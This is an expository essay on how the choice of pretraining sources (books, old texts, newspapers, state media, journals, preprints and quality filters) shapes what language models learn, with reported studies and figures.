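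Adding the full text of a book matters most when few people have quoted it. Jia and Nagaraj gave the same task to newer models, using 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. Books in the collection might differ from the rest in other ways, so they used publication year to isolate the effect of inclusion. Bibliotik's users covered some years better than others, and books from well-covered years were more likely to be in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj assumed that a year's coverage was unrelated to how easy the names in its books were to guess. They estimate that inclusion raised accuracy by 21–23% for OpenAI's models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model, but made no detectable difference for the smaller Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books.

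*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a reply to this study, objects that filling in names is a very narrow definition of performance. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that pirated books make models 20% better. It weakens the finding about popularity less, because that finding concerns recall. A developer who adds a broad collection of books probably reduces the advantage that famous books already have from the web.

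Some models can reproduce a popular book almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this every ten characters through the whole text. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least one in a thousand. This threshold is strict, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. Most models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and they extracted a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by prompting the model with its first few words.

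### Classics and library shelves

The best argument for giving classics a large weight is that they still attract readers long after their advertising stopped. People who buy a book in the same month may all be following the same fashion, but readers in 1850, 1920 and 2020 followed different ones. A book that pleased all of them probably has some merit that does not depend on any one fashion. The argument is somewhat weakened because these readers' judgements are not fully independent, since each generation of schoolchildren reads what the previous generation's teachers chose.

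Old books are also free to use. In the United States, those published before 1929 were out of copyright by 2024, and another year's books follow every January. Volunteer-run Project Gutenberg offers more than 75,000 digitized books, including many classics of Western literature. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that most developers consider large book collections essential but strongly want recent books, because historical texts can reflect a culture very different from today's. Copyright law sets the cut-off date for free books, so they don't cover later events such as the Second World War.

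The largest recent release of old books is a library collection rather than a canon. In June 2025 Harvard published the text of public-domain books from its shelves that Google had been scanning since 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) puts the collection at 242 billion tokens and includes a section on harmful language. A cleaned version, described in *Institutional Books* (2026), has 217 billion tokens from 983,000 volumes. If the Allen Institute had added one copy of the cleaned version to Olmo 3's pretraining data, it would have made up about 3.5% of the mixture.

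Few of those volumes are classics. Harvard's librarians acquired them for scholars, and the public may never have cared for most of them. The collection is therefore a broader record of what people published, but the argument from the test of time does not apply to it. Whether their books became classics or not, the writers needed the education and leisure to write them and the connections to get them printed. These requirements excluded most of the population and nearly all of the poor.

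### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on old writing, which shows fairly directly what models can and cannot learn from it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same model design and the same amount of computation.

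The twin did better on average, mainly on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. After seeing some examples, talkie could write a few one-line programs in Python, a programming language from 1991. Old text therefore seems to teach general skills about as well as the web does, at least for models of this size.

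Part of the remaining gap comes from bad scanning, which a developer could easily mistake for a problem with the old books themselves. Software that converts page images into text often garbles old print. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

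*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has the same difficulty. Its training data was 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Harvard's library books supplied 97.7% of the tokens, while parliamentary debates and court proceedings, the main records of speech, supplied less than half a percent. The model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 56% for talkie and 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Qwen's developers used far more text, however, so the comparison between talkie and its twin is better.

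Outdated facts are easy to find in these models' answers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports answers from talkie that call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The cut-off is imperfect because the filters missed some misdated documents and later editors' footnotes, and talkie's answers can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936.

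A model trained on old text learns its attitudes along with its facts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers entered the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a population study and invented contradictory figures. A neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", led to an ordinary birth notice. These are single samples, and the phrase about Galicia was a leading prompt, so they show that the prejudice can be drawn out but not how often it would appear unprompted. The researchers chose not to suppress it, because historians need a model that reproduces the period's writing as it was.

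Even for historians, a model of old text represents only what people wrote down. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a test of how well models can answer as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would. It warns that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved.

### Advice about marriage

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should marry a man she likes and trusts but is not in love with. The developer wants the chatbot to help her think through the decision, and has to divide part of the training corpus among social media, popular books and classics.

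Social media has thousands of recent first-hand accounts of marriages, including kinds that novelists rarely write about. But people post more when something is wrong, and readers may reward the most dramatic stories. Imagine 1,000 couples, of whom 900 are content and post about their marriage once a year, and 100 are unhappy and post 20 times a year. The unhappy couples would write 69% of the posts (2,000 out of 2,900). If half of their posts reached three upvotes, compared with a tenth of the contented couples' posts, they would account for 92% of the posts kept by a rule like GPT-2's (1,000 out of 1,090). The numbers are invented, but if readers favour drama, selecting posts by votes will add to the imbalance in who posts. The woman could easily conclude that most marriages are miserable.

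Popular novels have a different slant. In a romance, the heroine who settles for a man she merely likes has usually made a mistake, and the story tends to end around when the marriage begins. In a corpus with as large a share of romance as BookCorpus, that view would appear often. Recent popular books as a whole are much more varied, and include memoirs, books by marriage counsellors and novels about couples in middle age. They describe marriage under something like today's laws and expectations, and at enough length to show what follows from a decision.

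Her question also comes up in *Pride and Prejudice*. Charlotte Lucas accepts the foolish Mr Collins because she wants a comfortable home, and her friend Elizabeth is appalled. Austen gives Charlotte's reasons fairly and later shows the couple at home, so a reader can judge how the marriage turned out. Few posts show both the reasons for a decision and its results. But Charlotte's reasons depend on her time, when a woman of her class without money had few respectable ways to support herself. Under English law, a husband also took control of most of his wife's property. A model that learned her reasoning without learning these circumstances might give a modern woman advice that doesn't fit her life.

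Old etiquette advice is even more outdated. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes talkie's rules for a gentleman calling on a lady, which allow one visit a fortnight in winter and one a month in summer. That answer doesn't come only from the corpus, because Levine and colleagues also used etiquette manuals in talkie's post-training.

For this woman's question, recent popular books should probably get the largest share of the three, provided that no single genre dominates. Social media would be a useful supplement if the developer capped each account's contribution and ignored the votes. Classics should get a smaller share, with their dates attached so that the model can learn which century a piece of advice comes from. The experiments with tweets and old books did not test advice, so this ranking is a judgement. It would also change with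 the question. A novelist who wanted to know how a couple might have courted in 1810 would need the classics most, and somebody puzzled by a word in her boyfriend's message would do better with social media.

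## Text chosen by gatekeepers: newspapers, journals and preprint servers

A developer can rely on people who select text as part of their work, instead of on the public's likes and purchases. Editors decide what a newspaper prints. Referees, who are researchers in the same field, advise journals on which articles to accept. Preprint servers have moderators, who screen papers much more lightly than referees do. These gatekeepers keep out a lot of bad writing, but they have their own interests and habits. A developer also may not be allowed to use the text they select.

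### Newspapers

A good news article has a date, names its sources and has passed at least one editor. Its publisher prints corrections, and people libelled in the article can sue. Newspapers also record events that hardly anybody else writes about, such as a council's debate over a new road. A model that answers questions about public life needs accounts like these, which is the best reason to give newspapers a large weight.

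Leading news outlets were already prominent among the pages that Reddit users recommended. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the corpus of such pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* each supplied 1.5% of the documents, the *Washington Post* 1.2%, and the *New York Times* and Reuters 1.1% each.

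Gururangan and colleagues write that mainstream news forms the "overwhelming majority" of the collection. Their list of the ten largest domains isn't enough to show this, because those domains supplied 10.6% of the documents. If they had the same share of WebText2, they supplied about 2.3% of GPT-3's training tokens (10.6% of 22%), not far below Wikipedia's 3%. This estimate doesn't include any news in the web crawl.

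The people who write the news are a narrow group. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. Median pay for American reporters and news analysts was $35,950 in 2020, which makes the job hard to take without other financial support.

House styles narrow the language further. In 2013 the Associated Press told its writers to stop using the phrase "illegal immigrant". Many other American newsrooms follow its stylebook, so a few editors changed the wording of many articles. Whether or not they were right, training data drawn from those articles will contain one side's preferred vocabulary far more often than conversation would.

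Editors also have to choose which events to cover. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed a list of features that make an event more likely to become news, including bad outcomes, powerful countries and famous people. A small country may therefore appear in foreign newspapers mainly when it has a coup or an earthquake. Even if all of those articles are accurate, a model trained on them could learn very little about everyday life there.

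### Paywalls, crawler blocks and licensing deals

A developer who wants newspapers to supply a tenth of her corpus may find that the best ones don't allow her to collect their pages. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit and which pages they may take. Crawlers can ignore these instructions because the file doesn't block access.

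*How many news websites block AI crawlers?* (Fletcher, 2024) found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The rate was 79% in the United States but only 20% in Mexico and Poland. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites were blocking at least one crawler that collects training data by January 2026. In the same survey, 75% of the sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 62% blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training, according to Search Engine Journal.

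Some publishers now refuse all crawlers they have not approved. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, switched to this policy in May 2026. The *Journal* allows more than 60 crawlers, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) cites an analysis in which about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers had done the same.

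Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries and found opt-out rates from 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic). Often the owner had not made the decision; default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's records, which leave out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of registered Slovak domains suggests that these records miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

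Blocking crawlers matters more because good and bad newspapers don't do it equally. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared the crawler policies of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Rating for factual reporting | Block GPTBot | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| High | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Mixed | 8.4% | 91.6% |
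| Low | 3.7% | 96.3% |

Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of high-rated and low-rated outlets, then drops those that block GPTBot. The low-rated outlets would outnumber the high-rated ones by more than two to one (96.3/44.6), even though she did not choose to favor them.

Real corpora have changed in the same direction. In FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered English web pages from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Blocking may not explain all of that fall, and the ratings are one organisation's opinion. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that FineWeb's educational quality, as scored by a language model, improved slightly, so the damage may be mostly to news.

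Paywalls have been less effective than publishers hoped. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* found millions of paywalled articles in Common Crawl's archives, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. A block added today also doesn't remove copies already collected. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages.

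Licensing gives developers legal access to some of the newspapers that have blocked them, but it favours big publishers. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports an industry expert's impression that OpenAI signs one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a deal nor a lawsuit. Two developers with the same criteria for a good corpus could therefore end up with different newspapers because one had signed a contract.

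Besides learning from text in training, a chatbot may use retrieval, in which it searches for current pages and reads them before it replies. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, stress that what a model learned from can differ from what it looks up. Reddit supplied a steady 3.8% of the sources that ChatGPT's search cited until early August 2026, but only 0.5% by the middle of the month. OpenAI gave no explanation, and the drop could happen without any change to the model's past training. Publishers can also treat the two uses separately, because companies run different crawlers for each. In the January 2026 survey, 71% of the leading news sites blocked at least one retrieval crawler, slightly fewer than blocked training crawlers.

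Klonick and DiResta concede that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral, but they consider the old gatekeepers' choices "comparatively visible". A reader can see what the *Guardian* put on its front page but cannot find out whether a model's developer had permission to use it.

### State-controlled media

In many countries the government has final control over what newspapers print, and its own outlets usually try to reach as many readers as possible. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for state media, including both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

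The controlled share of state media rose mainly because independent outlets shrank. State media as a whole, controlled and independent, fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these totals by the controlled share shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of the corpus to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change in 2024 to independent publishers opting out of crawling. They applied 2025 labels to every year, so the parent of Voice of America counts as "controlled" throughout, although its label changed from "independent" only in 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

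State outlets supply a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and state-controlled outlets published over half of those. In Scottish Gaelic, state media supplied 6.4%, all from independent public broadcasters. A developer who adds every available Uyghur page to help Uyghur speakers also adds a good deal of government messaging.

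The most thorough evidence that such text affects models comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for five-word sequences that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of those in the corpus, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

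They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles. The models supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from the general web, which suggests the articles were in their training data.

To test whether state-coordinated articles could change a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on them. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Zuckerman notes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that the effect also spread to other languages, most noticeably Japanese and Korean.

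Waight and colleagues also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. A final study of 37 countries compared models' answers in each country's main language with their answers in English. Relative to the English answers, the main-language answers tended to favour the country's government more where the press was less free.

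Of these studies, only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of the text, but it used an old model and, like the experiment with popular tweets, further trained a finished model on one kind of writing. The comparisons between languages involve current commercial systems, but Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state scripting. The 37-country result is a correlation. Still, each study covers a gap in the others, and together they make a strong case that governments already affect models through the press.

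A developer who drew Chinese news articles at random, with equal probabilities, could reproduce the preferences of the officials who had approved them, even if nobody at the company preferred the Chinese government's view. Unlike readers of the *People's Daily*, who know who publishes it, readers of the model's answers would have no way to notice. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' concern that a model "severs information and opinion from their source".

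### Journals

Before a journal publishes an article, referees who know the subject check its reasoning and methods. The authors must describe what they did in enough detail for others to criticise it. For a question such as whether a drug works, journals contain the original evidence, which most newspaper articles on the subject summarise. The case for a large weight is therefore stronger for journals than for any other source, at least on questions that research can answer.

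But referees and editors like new, positive results, and researchers know this. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had required companies to register the trials in advance.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
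|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

According to the FDA, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive. The journals reported 51 of the trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. A model trained on all of those articles would learn that the drugs almost never fail. Adding more journals or reweighting the articles would not help, because the other 23 trials had no chance of appearing in the corpus. The missing evidence was in the FDA's files, which a developer looking for high-quality text might never think to include.

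Many published findings also fail when other scientists repeat the work. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three leading journals and reported in 2015 that 36% of the replications gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. A replication can fail even when the original finding is true. After a failed replication, the original article and the articles that cite it remain in the record, and together they usually contain far more text than the replication.

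Journals can retract an article that turns out to be wrong or fraudulent, and they retracted more than 10,000 in 2023. A retraction doesn't delete the copies on other websites. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider looked at more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. A developer can remove retracted articles using a public database such as Retraction Watch's, but removing every later paragraph that relies on them would be much harder.

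Most people who publish in journals work at universities, hospitals or companies with money for research, and most of the prominent journals are in English. The share of research that is in English depends partly on which sources are searched. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues searched in 16 languages for scientific documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014, including books and theses as well as articles, and found that 36% were not in English. A developer who collects only from the big international journals would miss many local studies, often written by the people closest to the species concerned.

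Paywalls and contracts also affect which journal articles developers can use. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, agreed to give Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of about $10 million. Without such a deal, developers depend on open-access articles and copies that authors post online, and some fields have many more of these than others.

### Preprint servers

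Researchers can post a paper on a preprint server within days of finishing it, without waiting for referees, and it is usually free to read. Negative results have a better chance of appearing, since no editor has to find them interesting. These advantages, along with the typesetting code that the Allen Institute wanted, help explain why arXiv is used so heavily in training. Olmo 3's pretraining included about 20 times as many tokens from arXiv as from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

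The arXiv began in 1991 as a service for physicists. Well over a third of new submissions are now in computer science, and computer science, mathematics and physics together make up the great majority. Economics and quantitative biology have small sections, while history, law and literature have none. Biologists and medical researchers mostly use two other servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv. A developer who takes a tenth of her corpus from "preprints" is therefore taking most of that tenth from a few technical subjects, written by people who share the habits of a small profession.

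Moderators at arXiv check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not referee it. Language models have made this screening harder because they can produce scholarly-looking text in minutes. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them, explaining that AI had made such papers fast and easy to write. For these two kinds of paper, arXiv now relies on the peer review that preprints were supposed to bypass. It still accepts research papers with new results without peer review, so the rule reduces machine-written text in the collection but can't eliminate it.

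The lack of refereeing may do less harm than one would expect. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared preprints from early 2020 with the versions that journals later published. The abstract's conclusions changed in 17% of COVID-19 papers and 7% of other papers, and most of the changes did not reverse the main message. But the comparison covers only preprints that journals eventually accepted, not those that referees rejected.

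### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

Newspapers, journals and preprint servers can cover the same claim differently in a single year, as they did in the dispute over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors hoped would treat COVID-19.

In March 2020 a team in Marseille reported that hydroxychloroquine helped clear the coronavirus. The study covered 36 patients, 20 of whom took the drug. It left out six other treated patients who had not finished the course, including one who died and three who went into intensive care. It appeared as a preprint and in a journal in the same week. In May *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients that associated the drug with more deaths. The journal retracted it in June, after the company that had supplied the data refused to let independent auditors see it.

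The best evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that assigned patients to treatments at random. Of 1,561 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 who received usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 5 June, the investigators announced that the drug did not help. They posted a preprint in mid-July and published the full article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October.

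A model trained mainly on newspapers from 2020 would have seen the trial's result first. It would also have seen many articles about Donald Trump, who called the drug a potential "game changer" in March and said in May that he was taking it. The model might have learned to treat the drug as an issue in American politics simply because there was so much of this coverage. But newspapers also did some of the checking that *The Lancet*'s referees had not done. Reporters at the *Guardian* found that the data company had hardly any staff with scientific training.

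A corpus heavy in preprints would have had the RECOVERY trial's full results three months before one heavy in journals. It would also have had many small, hurried studies, and a training corpus weights papers by length, regardless of how many patients they studied. Ten preprints about 40 patients each would have several times as much text as RECOVERY's one paper, although they covered 400 patients in total and RECOVERY covered 4,716.

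By December the journals had the most reliable record of the three, provided somebody had removed the *Lancet* article. A journal corpus that stopped at the end of August would have lacked the full report of the largest trial, although smaller trials already in print also found no benefit. A filter for retracted papers would have missed the Marseille study at the time, because its journal did not retract it until December 2024.

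### Elitism and expertise

Critics can fairly call a corpus built from these sources elitist. Gururangan and colleagues argue that relatively powerful people already write a disproportionate share of the text in standard corpora. A developer who gives extra weight to the *New York Times*, *The Lancet* and arXiv adds to the influence of graduates who write formal English and have the time and connections to get published.

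The reply is that some people know more than others about particular subjects. Most of us consult a cardiologist about chest pain because cardiologists have studied many hearts and have been right about them more often than our neighbours. This weights opinions by reliability and has little to do with social rank. The people who gain most from an accurate medical answer may well be those who can't afford to see a doctor, so giving the medical literature less weight for the sake of equality could hurt the people it was supposed to help.

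Like weighting by reliability in general, though, the reply does not cover questions of value or the choice of topics. Knowing how well a vaccine works does not make someone an authority on whether a government should require it. Researchers study what somebody will fund and journals will print, so a disease of poor farmers may get less attention than baldness. Licensing deals, not needing a salary and fluent English also bring advantages that are not expertise.

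Experts can also be late. In the spring of 2020, many doctors expected mild cases of COVID-19 to clear up within about two weeks. Patients who were still ill months later compared their symptoms on social media, and in May one of them, the archaeologist Elisa Perego, used the name "long Covid" on Twitter. Journals began covering the condition later. For a few months, a developer who wanted her corpus to cover it would have needed the patients' posts, although she could not have told from the posts alone which symptoms the virus had caused.

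## Choosing text by quality filter or by benchmark score

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the public or on gatekeepers can choose text by calculation. A quality filter scores every document and keeps those with high scores. Mixture optimisation sets the weight of each source using the test results of small trial models. Both methods still depend on somebody's preferences, even though they run automatically on billions of documents, because somebody has to supply the examples of good text for the filter or the tests for the trial models.

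### How a quality filter works

OpenAI built its filter for GPT-3 in three steps:

1. It collected text that it considered good, from Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended on Reddit, along with a random sample of ordinary web pages.
2. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two groups apart by their words.
3. It ran the classifier on the whole web crawl. Each page got a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belonged to the good group.

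The classifier has no information about quality beyond these examples. If they include few recipes, even a well-written recipe will probably get a low score.

Brown and colleagues wanted to keep some low-scoring pages for variety, so they made the selection partly random. Under their rule, a page with score s survived with probability

1 / (2 − s)⁹

The filter always kept a page that scored 1. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, compared with 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. Many later developers instead keep the highest-scoring pages, up to a fixed share of the total.

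A page can score highly even if its kind is rare in the good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier compares how common a kind of page is in the good text with how common it is on the web. Being rare on the web therefore raises a page's score as much as being common in the good text. Suppose one kind makes up 10% of both, while another makes up 1% of the good text and 0.05% of the web. The first scores 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5 and the second scores 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.95, even though the good text contains ten times as much of the first.

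They tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on web text, filtered at different levels of strictness using several sets of examples of good text. Stricter filtering mostly raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But it often made them worse at predicting the good text itself, so the filters seem to help mainly by removing bad pages. The best scores came from using ARC-Easy as the example of good text, which meant selecting web pages that resembled the test questions.

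### High school newspapers

Researchers seldom know who wrote a web page, so it is hard to find out whose writing a filter drops. Gururangan and colleagues studied American high school newspapers instead, because they could match a school's address to census data. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from 1,410 schools.

OpenAI had not released its filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it to distinguish good text, represented by 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText, from 240 million words of ordinary web pages. The rebuilt filter sorted 92% of unseen text correctly. They then compared the filter's average scores for 968 schools, estimating the effect of each school characteristic while holding the others constant.

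| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County is more urban by 14 percentage points | 1 point |
| Share of local adults with degrees is higher by 17 percentage points | 1 point |
| Local home values are twice as high | 1 point |
| School has four times as many students | 1 point |
| School is public instead of private | 1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but wealth, education and city life tend to occur together. One school might have 2,000 students and be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students and be in an entirely rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. By the published estimates, the urban school's articles would score about 14 points higher. OpenAI's selection rule would magnify this difference, since a page that scores 0.36 is about twice as likely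 to be kept as one that scores 0.22.

These characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample was limited to schools that used one website template. Subject matter made a much larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles containing "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so part of the gap could exist because students in some places write more about national politics.

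Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores matched other standards of quality poorly. Scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. On essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the scores had little relation to the examiners' marks. They depended mostly on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored nearly 70 points higher than essays about travelling in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below the self-published novels in BookCorpus, which the researchers call fan fiction.

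The result for news is the most worrying, because a developer might reasonably expect a "quality" filter to keep out false reports. The classifier scored articles only by their vocabulary, and an unreliable outlet can use the same vocabulary as good journalism.

### The C4 blocklist

A cruder kind of filter removes every document that contains a forbidden word. Google used one to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from web pages collected in April 2019. The word list's original purpose was to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Forbidding a word needlessly does more harm in a corpus, because the filter removes every document containing the word rather than a single suggestion.

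*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long document has more chances to include a forbidden word. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into groups with largely sexual content. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

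The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. The list therefore mostly removed what its users wanted to remove, but it also removed articles about dating and same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model based on tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These labels are uncertain because a model trained on tweets may mislabel web pages. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished C4 corpus, and restoring the removed documents would raise that only to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage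 must therefore have come from earlier filters, the web itself or the model's failure to detect the dialect.

### Websites and their makers

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) did a much broader audit in *AboutMe*. They ran six quality filters and four language detectors on a random page from each of 10.3 million websites whose makers describe themselves on an "about" page.

Scores varied widely by occupation. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter would remove 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on most of the filters, but a page's subject affected its score more. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to gave high scores to news, while filters trained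 on Wikipedia itself favoured science and entertainment.

In other results, the filters did not favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which have professional editors, to do better than individuals, but individuals did better on nearly every filter. A country's wealth also had no significant relationship with its pages' scores.

The language detectors, which are meant only to identify English, did reject pages from some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector misclassified as foreign text.

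### Filters for educational value

Newer filters often replace the examples of good text with a written definition. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, the builders asked a large language model to rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it on the rest of the pages and kept those that scored at least 3.

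The preference now comes from the instructions given to the larger model. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, quotes the instructions used for FineWeb-Edu. They call for text that is useful for "teaching from primary school to grade school", so a profound essay on grief might not qualify.

Developers still use and refine this method. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers tightened an educational filter during training, from the top 50% of documents to the top 35%. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores pages on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and keeps those above the median on all three. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that "text quality" was too ambiguous for a model to rate consistently, so the researchers asked it about educational value, science content and toxicity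 instead.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how two popular filters change a corpus. They classified 200 billion tokens of web pages by topic and format, then compared each category's share before and after filtering. One filter was FineWeb-Edu's. The other, from a project called DCLM, was trained mainly on conversations with GPT-4 and on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

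| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Developers use both as quality filters, but one nearly halves the share of comment sections in the data and the other increases it by half. Choosing between them therefore also affects how much casual writing by ordinary people the model is trained on.

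Wettig and colleagues then copied only the shares of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produced, and picked pages at random within each group. Models trained on this text achieved 84% of the filter's average improvement on nine tests. Much of the filter's benefit therefore comes from the weights it implicitly gives to topics and formats. The same experiment with the DCLM filter reproduced only 35% of the improvement, so that filter must depend more on differences between individual pages.

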